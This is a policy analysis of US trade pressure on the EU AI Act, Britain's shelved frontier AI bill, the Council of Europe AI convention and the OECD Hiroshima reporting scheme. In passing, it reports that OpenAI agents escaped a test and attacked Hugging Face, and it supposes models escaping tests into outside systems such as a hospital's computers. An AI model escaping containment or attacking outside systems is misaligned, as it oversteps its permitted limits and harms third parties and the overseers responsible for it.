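American officials cannot repeal the EU AI Act, but they can make it expensive for Europe to enforce. They can threaten a penalty in an unrelated area, such as a tariff on wine, and offer to withdraw the threat if the EU drops the rule. This coercion across policy areas works by giving people outside the AI debate a reason to oppose the rule. French winemakers, for example, would have a stake in how Brussels regulates software if the regulation caused them to lose American customers.

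Even a small US tariff increase could involve far more money than an AI Act fine. The EU sold roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of it would come to about €5.3 billion a year if trade did not shrink, almost nine times the largest fine the AI Act allows for a developer with €20 billion in turnover. European exporters would not bear the whole cost, since American importers pay the tariff and pass some of it on to their customers, but a modest regulatory case in Brussels can still become a large problem for European trade officials.

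### How a Section 301 investigation works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), who runs American trade policy, investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or restrictions on foreign services. USTR only has to find that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens US commerce, which includes services and investment (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). The practice need not break a treaty. A European safety requirement that costs OpenAI money could meet this test.

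USTR's 2026 case on excess manufacturing capacity shows the usual steps:

1. USTR opens the case with a public notice and asks for talks with the foreign government. It did so on 11 March for 16 economies, including the EU.
2. Companies and other interested parties comment and testify. USTR received 1,070 comments and heard nearly 140 witnesses, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026).
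3. USTR decides whether it can act and proposes a response. The law allows 12 months for this, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) notes, and USTR took about eight and a half.
4. The public comments on the proposal, in this case until 5 January 2027, and USTR holds another hearing before it imposes anything.

A determined administration can move faster. On 12 March 2026, USTR opened a separate case on goods made with forced labour, and the resulting tariffs took effect on 24 July.

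In an ordinary negotiation, either side can walk away and keep what it had, but during a Section 301 investigation USTR can impose tariffs on its own if the talks fail. USTR makes the complaint, investigates it and rules on it, whereas in a World Trade Organization (WTO) case an independent panel decides whether a rule breaks an agreement that both governments have signed. American courts can review USTR's decision, but the law firm King & Spalding finds that they have largely upheld the use of Section 301 and look mainly at whether USTR followed the required procedure.

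After France introduced a tax on digital services in 2019, USTR investigated and drew up tariffs on French cosmetics, soaps and leather goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigations*. USTR then suspended the tariffs in favour of international tax talks. France still has the tax, and ITIF (2026), a think tank that supports retaliation, says the talks have yet to produce results.

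Section 301 became more important on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025 under an emergency-powers law. *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations into Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, links the new investigations to that ruling. Trump had been able to announce emergency tariffs overnight, but a Section 301 tariff takes months of procedure, so it matters whether he has started that procedure or only talked about it.

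### The threats and the deal of 2025

In February 2025, weeks after returning to office, Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. The White House singled out two EU laws, neither of which regulates how developers test frontier models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks to users.

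That July, after threatening a 30% tariff on European goods, Trump settled for a ceiling of 15% on most of them. In a joint statement on 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telecoms companies want to charge firms such as Netflix and Google for the traffic they generate. The statement did not mention the AI Act. Four days later Trump threatened tariffs again, this time over digital taxes and market rules that he said "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology".

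The US government objected to Europe's AI rules through diplomatic channels. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July anyway. These objections are the most direct US pressure on the frontier rules on record, and they do not seem to have come with a specific tariff threat.

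In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the DSA. According to TechInformed, USTR responded by threatening fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral as examples. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU's technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies".

Such threats sometimes work. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, Canada scrapped a digital tax in June 2025, hours before it was due to start, while the EU kept fining American companies. The EU has a much larger market than Canada and depends less on American customers. Since 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has also allowed it to retaliate when another country uses trade to force a change in its policies, though the EU does not appear to have used the law over digital rules.

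### Google's fines and Trump's threat

By April 2026, the pressure had at least led to talks. USTR Jamieson Greer said his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF proposed an investigation of the DMA in case those talks failed. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

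News broke on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had written to Trump asking for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's DMA and DSA. They said the laws unfairly burdened Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

On the 23rd the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states paid in. He also said the fine created uncertainty for the 2025 trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

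On the 24th Trump, objecting to fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, announced that the United States would immediately investigate the EU under Section 301. He said he expected to impose heavy tariffs as soon as possible. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant interviewed by 冯, said that such retaliation extends the dispute beyond technology and may hurt European exporters with no connection to the sector.

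Google's dispute with Brussels did involve AI, but through competition law. That same month, the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, already used, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has appealed. An American negotiator could fairly call the order a European rule on AI, though it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

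### Whether an investigation has begun

A president's post does not open a trade case; USTR has to do that, normally with a notice like the one it published in the Federal Register in March for the manufacturing case. Many people still took Trump at his word. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported him as saying that his administration was launching an investigation, and ITIF welcomed the move the same day.

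Four months later it apparently had not done so. On 22 November Politico reported that USTR was preparing to investigate the DMA and other digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. Six days later, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to begin "formally initiating this investigation". The column argued that he should prefer goals that need no votes in Congress, because Democrats were about to control it. Its complaints were about the DMA, the DSA, digital taxes and network fees, and did not include the AI Act.

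If USTR opened a case in mid-December and moved as quickly as it did in the forced-labour investigation, tariffs could follow by late April 2027. At the pace of the manufacturing case, USTR would not propose tariffs until about the end of August.

The tariffs that USTR proposed in late November 2026 are separate from the promised retaliation, though easy to mistake for it. They respond to alleged overcapacity in manufacturing and partly replace the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down, according to The Korea Times' *US poised to unveil new tariffs targeting S. Korea* (2026). The EU's rate would be 15%, including ordinary customs duties and the forced-labour tariffs, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). That matches the ceiling agreed in 2025, so the proposal adds no visible penalty for the EU's digital rules. American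 negotiators could still bring up those rules while settling the final rate.

The US government has also tried the European courts, a route that, unlike a tariff, leaves the decision to European judges. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reported that the Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have its DSA fine annulled. A department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The case concerns content rules, but a developer could make a similar argument if the AI Office tried to penalise it for an unreleased model that escaped from a test in California.

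### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

If US trade pressure affected the AI Act itself, the effect is most likely to appear in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

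There is some evidence that US pressure contributed to the Omnibus proposal. It came three months after Trump's August threat, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been pressing the Europeans to reconsider their digital rules. Five days after the proposal, Lutnick told ministers in Brussels that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on a more balanced approach to digital regulation. He was asking for further changes, so he evidently did not think the Omnibus had settled the matter.

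Late technical standards are a more convincing cause of the delay. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn these aims into specifications that companies could follow, but they missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a hospital supplier would have had to prove compliance with requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. The Commission originally proposed to apply the requirements once the standards were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. It would have had no reason to tie the delay to the standards if it had only wanted to please Washington.

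In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first. But it had already begun cutting regulation in many fields after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness, which he delivered before Trump won the election.

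The strongest evidence against US pressure as the cause of the delays is that the Omnibus left unchanged the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These duties fall mainly on US developers, so an EU yielding to US pressure should have delayed them first. Instead, it postponed rules that matter at least as much to European banks, manufacturers and software firms. The Commission's proposal would even have widened the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

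None of this rules out American influence. American companies sell hiring software too, and the trade dispute may have helped officials who already favoured a delay to win the argument inside the Commission. The EU may also have given up the original dates for the high-risk rules to protect rules it cared about more. Still, the missing standards and the lobbying from within Europe would probably have caused the delay even without US pressure.

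The influence of US pressure is also hard to separate from that of business in the case of the EU's laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains. The EU narrowed these laws under pressure from business, and the United States replied that this did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Although the 2025 joint statement named these laws, European companies wanted much of what the United States wanted.

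### Whether the Commission is holding back

American pressure could also weaken a law without changing its text, if officials open fewer cases or settle for smaller fines. The Financial Times found some evidence of this in the Commission's treatment of large platforms. According to Mediafax, which relayed the report, Trump's tariff threats had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months and exposed disagreements about how firmly to apply the new rules. One European official said they were not stupid and avoided needless provocation over technology.

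Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps Brussels from opening investigations into American companies. He was speaking on the record and had an obvious reason to deny it, while the anonymous official's account is easier to believe because it was an awkward admission. But both accounts could be true, since the Commission could open every case it should and still time the decision for a quieter month or impose a lower fine.

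The Commission's fines are mixed evidence on whether US pressure has softened its enforcement. By early December 2026 it had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases under the DSA but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined two Chinese companies, AliExpress and Temu, €550 million and €200 million. X, the only American company, got the smallest fine. That could suggest leniency towards American companies, though the three were accused of different things. The Chinese fines undercut Trump's claim, which ITIF quotes, that such rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". The Commission also fined Google under the DMA while the trade deal was at stake and Congress was already calling for retaliation.

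All these cases involve platforms. On frontier AI, the Commission sent its first formal questions to developers about a month after Trump's July threat, so the threat did not stop it from starting. But asking questions is a small step, and the AI Office has not yet gone further. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is building a careful case or is afraid to finish one.

The first large fine under the AI Act would be a better test. Trump's July threat followed a fine on an American company, and he could easily describe a penalty on OpenAI in the same terms. The Act may have stayed out of the trade dispute so far mainly because nobody has paid a fine under it. But Trump has himself asked the same developers to hire outside auditors, so he would find it harder to present a European demand for outside testing as an attack on American business.

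### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, although the Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the commitment more cautiously that July and has not passed a bill since. Its AI Security Institute has expertise in testing frontier models but does so under voluntary agreements, so the UK has no legal duty that could replace the one the US government dropped.

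The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Britain had just joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The Guardian's report is the best evidence of American influence, but it indicates only that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington and attract AI companies. It does not show that American negotiators asked Britain to drop the bill, or that Britain received a lower tariff in return.

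As far as is known, the trade talks between the US and Britain seem to have focused on subjects other than AI. In the May 2025 deal, Britain won lower tariffs on cars and gave American farmers better access for beef and ethanol. In a September 2026 Financial Times interview, carried in The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit*, Greer accused Britain of choosing "Brussels over America". He complained about food standards, industrial standards and British tariffs, but the article does not mention AI.

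Domestic politics explains at least part of the delay. In 2025 ministers fought a long parliamentary battle over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. They then talked of a broader bill covering both copyright and safety, which was bound to take longer. They were also counting on AI investment for economic growth. Ministers may well have worried about Washington's reaction, but there is no public evidence that Britain traded the bill away.

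## The Council of Europe convention, signed but not ratified by the US

Britain has no frontier AI law, but on 5 September 2024 it and the United States signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments negotiated the treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that has 46 member countries and is separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer there.

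The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but has not ratified it, and a country normally takes on a treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. Ratification could make the convention a useful hedge, because a new president cannot cancel an international obligation simply by revoking a predecessor's orders.

### What governments would have to do

Article 1 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to ensure that AI is developed and used in ways "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The duties fall on governments rather than companies. Each government must "adopt or maintain" measures on subjects such as transparency, discrimination and privacy. If an AI system significantly affects people's rights, those people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and they must be able to complain to an authority.

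Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a frontier safety rule. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

The articles do not mention biological weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control, and they set no computing threshold. Their general wording can fairly be read to cover catastrophic risks, since an engineered pandemic would violate many people's right to life, but each government would still decide what to do about those risks.

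The phrase "adopt or maintain" gives governments a lot of freedom. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a government may rely on measures it already has, which can include guidance and other steps with no legal force. A country could therefore ratify the convention without passing a law.

The convention excludes national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers dual-use systems when people use them for other purposes. A commercial chatbot would still be covered even if the army also used it.

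The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A planned training run would probably not be covered, but a test from which an agent escaped into a hospital's computers might be. The treaty provides a clearer basis for covering such accidents than the EU AI Act does.

Governments would mostly supervise themselves. Each must appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no fixed meeting schedule and can make only non-binding recommendations. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty creates no inspectors, fines or court.

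### How companies became a matter of choice

The first public drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compares the drafts and shows that negotiators removed this direct regulation of companies in July 2023. They also removed specific rights for individuals, such as a right to have a person review an AI system's decision.

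A month before that draft appeared, the Euractiv article *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* reported an American-led push to exclude private companies. The dispute deadlocked the talks in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted in.

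The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted to cover both sectors by default. But Squire Patton Boggs (2024) notes that European countries also wanted American support, since the leading AI companies are in the United States. That gave US negotiators considerable influence even though they were observers without a vote. They were still seeking to exclude companies when the final talks took place in March, according to CADE Project's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

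The result was a compromise in Article 3. Every government that joins must address the risks from private companies, so the United States did not get a pure opt-in. But a government can choose between applying the treaty's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies, and it can change that choice at any time. According to the explanatory report, the duty does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough.

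The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full. Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ much in practice, because even a government that applies the treaty to companies must decide how to turn its broad principles into national rules.

It is hard to establish how much of this was due to the United States. The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, and it refused Stoyanova access to the preparatory documents. Successive drafts and press reports make American influence very likely, but several other governments wanted the same thing.

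These negotiators worked for the Biden administration, which was willing to regulate companies at home but resisted a treaty that would have required the United States to keep doing so. Trump's reversal in 2025 therefore did not cause the weak clause.

### What the signature commits the US to

A signature has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but American officials have generally accepted this duty as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and regard as binding.

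In practice the duty is very light. A standard example of a breach is a state that signs a treaty promising to return works of art, then destroys them before ratifying. Revoking Biden's AI order was reversible, since a later president could require the reports again with another order. The AI convention also accepts voluntary measures, so it would be hard to argue that ending a compulsory one defeated the convention's purpose.

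To ratify the treaty, a president would normally need the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and would then deposit a formal document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Biden left office less than five months after the signing and does not appear to have sent the treaty to the Senate. From January 2027, the 56 senators on the Democratic side would need at least 11 Republicans to join them if everyone voted, and Trump could still refuse to complete the ratification.

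The United States has ratified a Council of Europe treaty before. It signed the Convention on Cybercrime in November 2001, and the Senate approved it in August 2006. But that treaty helped American police get evidence from abroad, which gave senators a practical reason to support it.

A president can also undo a signature without asking Congress. Bill Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000. In May 2002 George W. Bush's administration told the United Nations in a short letter that the United States did not intend to join and so had no legal obligations from its signature. Trump did much the same in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which Barack Obama's administration had signed.

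Trump does not seem to have done this with the AI convention, and his administration appears to have said nothing publicly about it since he returned to office. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law.

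Withdrawing the signature would take only a letter, but it would free the government from almost nothing, which may be why nobody has bothered.

### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. It could not bind anyone in 2026, because even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, its waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until 1 February 2027.

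The only ratification came from the EU, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs three ratifications from member states and one from any other signatory.

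The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, so its ratification gave American developers no new duties in Europe. Once in force, the treaty might make it slightly more awkward for the EU to weaken the act under US trade pressure. But the EU could amend its declaration to rely instead on "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine has said it will use. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies in full. The database lists no declaration from the United States.

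### If the US had ratified in 2024

Even if Biden had persuaded the Senate to approve the treaty within weeks and had ratified it before the end of 2024, it would not have been in force when Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. Even with the EU's later ratification, the treaty would have had only two of the five ratifications it needs.

Even if the United States and other countries had ratified the treaty and it had already been in force, Trump could still have revoked the order under American law. The treaty requires governments to adopt measures, and US courts generally do not enforce such an obligation against a company until Congress passes legislation to implement it. Other governments could have complained that the United States was violating the treaty, but only if the revocation had left it without the required measures.

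**Incident reporting.** Biden's order did not require companies to report accidents, so there was no federal reporting duty for the treaty to preserve, and the treaty would not have created one. The treaty requires governments to monitor for harm and to exchange useful information about risks, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. The duty to exchange information gives governments some reason to collect reports, but it doesn't oblige them to demand reports from developers.

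Model testing is where the treaty would have had the best chance of limiting the reversal, because Article 16 mentions testing before release, whereas Biden's order mainly required companies to report tests they had chosen to run. But the United States had fought for the freedom to treat companies differently from public authorities, and would surely have used it. The AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements, which continued under CAISI, would probably have met the treaty's standard, so the government could have dropped the compulsory reports on test results without breaching the treaty. The reports on planned training runs would have been even easier to drop, because the treaty exempts research and development.

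**Published safety plans.** Here too, there was no federal publication requirement to preserve, since the order told companies to report to the government in confidence. The treaty requires "adequate" transparency and the documentation of risks but does not require developers to publish a plan. According to the explanatory report, the documentation may include public reporting of harm where appropriate.

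The treaty would therefore have preserved none of the revoked duties on developers. It would have had more effect on government agencies' own use of AI, where its principles apply in full.

Ratification might have helped the states a little. A federal country can join with a reservation that respects the division of powers between its national government and its states. For provisions that fall to the states, the national government must then inform them of its "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. The administration would probably reply that AI development is interstate commerce and so a federal matter.

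Even if the US had ratified the treaty, Trump could have withdrawn from it. Withdrawal requires about three months' notice, so a notice received on 20 January 2025 would have taken effect on 1 May. Presidents of both parties have withdrawn from ratified treaties without a vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether they may.

### The case for a weak treaty

The treaty's defenders can accept most of this and still think it was worth signing. Hickok and Shattuck (2024) pointed out in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that many governments were writing AI policies with little agreement on basic norms. On this view, the convention is useful mainly because it gives governments common terms. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and closely matches the one in the EU AI Act. Shared definitions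 make it easier for governments to compare their rules and, eventually, to accept one another's tests.

Stoyanova also argues that the treaty's broad wording need not make its obligations weak, because courts can use its principles to develop human rights law. That is plausible in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The court has no authority over the United States, so this would affect American developers only through their business in Europe.

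The drafters chose a broad text deliberately. A 2020 study for the Council of Europe had presented a framework convention as one option, arguing in its favor that detailed rules might be premature and that governments would commit more readily to general ones. Governments have still been slow to commit, with one ratification in just over two years. Javadi suggests in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the compromises made in Strasbourg could foreshadow trouble for similar efforts at the UN.

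Governments can add stricter agreements to a framework later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it, but two years later many of the same governments agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, and one of these could cover incident reports or tests of frontier models. The ozone talks had strong American support, however. A protocol on frontier AI would need that support even more, because most of the companies developing it are American.

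A later president could join the convention using the existing US signature, without reopening the negotiations, and might not need the Senate. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution by executive action, arguing that existing American law was enough to comply with it. A president could try the same argument here, since the AI convention lets governments rely on measures they already have. He could also declare that the treaty's principles apply in full to companies. But he would still need a federal rule to make developers report their tests or accidents, and his successor could revoke that rule unless Congress had written it into law.

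## Voluntary reporting under the OECD Hiroshima framework

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes the United States. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The scheme imposes no legal duty, so it needs no ratification and a new president has nothing to revoke. This may be why it has survived Trump's return to office, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each filing twice since then.

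### The code and the questionnaire

The framework grew out of the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly on models and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire. It tested the questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD opened the scheme to everyone on 7 February 2025, 18 days after Trump revoked the Biden order.

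The original questionnaire has 39 questions in seven areas (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The areas are risk evaluation, risk management and security, public documentation of models, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in an OECD country or in one of several others that have joined the OECD's work on AI. There is no minimum computing power or revenue, and participants include a preparatory school in South Korea, which has filed twice.

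The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each participant to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can ask for more information. Its only penalty is to remove an organisation from its web page of participants, which it can do if a report lapses or the organisation acts inconsistently with what it reported.

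The rule about acting out of line with a report could have applied to OpenAI. The company wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that red-team exercises "require a controlled environment to avoid leakage or unintended exposure". Fifteen months later, its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. There is no public sign that the OECD asked about this, and it published a new report from OpenAI on 2 October 2026. The earlier report may still have been accurate, since a safeguard can fail after being correctly described, but nobody at the OECD has the job of checking.

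### Who filed and who came back

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the organisations that filed in 2025 appear to have filed again. The table gives the publication dates for the main American developers.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April | 2 October |
| OpenAI | 15 April | 2 October |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 2 October |
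| Google | 18 April | Probably 2 October |
| Amazon | 31 October | None by 30 November |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

Amazon's absence may only be temporary, since it was one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file under a revised questionnaire (OECD, 2026). The absence of Meta and xAI, the two American developers with the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, is a bigger gap, because a voluntary scheme cannot require them to take part.

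Anthropic's two reports came out nearly 18 months apart, as did OpenAI's and Microsoft's, although the rules call for a report every year. The OECD may have caused some of the delay. It was revising the questionnaire during that time, and it published 31 of the 35 new reports on a single day, so companies may have filed months earlier. But for most of 2026, the public had only descriptions from spring 2025, written before many of the models then in use existed.

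The growth in the second round came mostly from outside the United States, which had seven participants in both years. France went from no participants to ten. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the revised framework, which the OECD had simplified for small and medium-sized firms.

### What analysts found in the first reports

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen of the organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details about particular models, and one focused on models. These differences make the reports difficult to compare, since one company may describe a general policy where another describes a test.

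Many of the questions cover whether an organisation does something, but not how. So companies wrote that they ran red-team tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The large model developers relied heavily on documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in these reports than they could, and instead direct readers to material they control.

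The reports also differed in length. Anthropic's was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026).

Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire could help an organisation clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. Business customers could use the answers to question a supplier. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participants, proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but met objections. A ranking would have put pressure on companies with weak practices, though it might also have discouraged some of them from filing.

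The OECD has planned a similar review of the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but does not seem to have published it yet.

### Anthropic's answer on incidents

The questionnaire asks how a company shares information about AI incidents and whether it reports them publicly. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website and adds only that Anthropic had signed an agreement on sharing information about threats within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. For how Anthropic deals with incidents, the report refers readers to another section, on monitoring after release. That section describes ways for outsiders to report flaws to the company, including a disclosure policy and a private "bug bounty" programme that pays people for finding them.

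SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a frontier AI framework that includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine the company for not following that framework. Anthropic must also report the incidents, but only to the state and in confidence.

The OECD's question is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it asks about AI incidents in general, while SB 53's definition leaves out many in which nobody is hurt. A company that answered fully could therefore tell the public more than California requires. Anthropic's answer doesn't say whether it publishes incidents at all, but the OECD accepted it because the company had answered the question and said where to look.

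### What survived the federal reversal

The reporting scheme has survived, though it has not been tested much. It opened after Trump revoked the Biden order, so only the underlying code existed before the reversal. His administration has not visibly tried to close the scheme, and the OECD was not among the 66 international organisations he ordered the US to leave in January 2026.

Participation has held up fairly well among the developers that joined at the start, but their reasons may have little to do with the scheme being voluntary. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, notes that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that already writes safety documents for the EU and California can answer the OECD's questions with little extra work, as Anthropic did with its links. Without those laws, filing would take more work and companies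 would have fewer documents to link to. Both rounds took place while the EU's AI Act was law, so the record can't show how many companies would file without it.

The content has survived least well. Anthropic's 2025 OECD report referred several times to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the report's wording stayed the same when the company dropped its pause pledge from that policy in February 2026. Anthropic has also changed its Transparency Hub, where it now confirms that it uses its separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. California therefore probably could never have enforced the pledge through the act's framework rules, and the OECD had no means of enforcing it either.

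Even complete, detailed answers would replace only part of what Order 14110 required. The original questionnaire has questions about how a company tests its models and protects their weights, but none about its planned training runs. A company can also describe its testing in general terms without giving any results.

### Washington's position and the 2027 presidency

The Trump administration rejects international regulation of AI but not all cooperation. At their summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to restricted American models (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Before the summit, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) described the American goal as keeping the country dominant in AI without mandatory rules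 for its developers.

Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, was more direct in September. He wanted the EU to work with the United States on AI, but said his government would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. A questionnaire without penalties is compatible with that position, which helps explain why the scheme has been left alone. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that it could withstand opposition.

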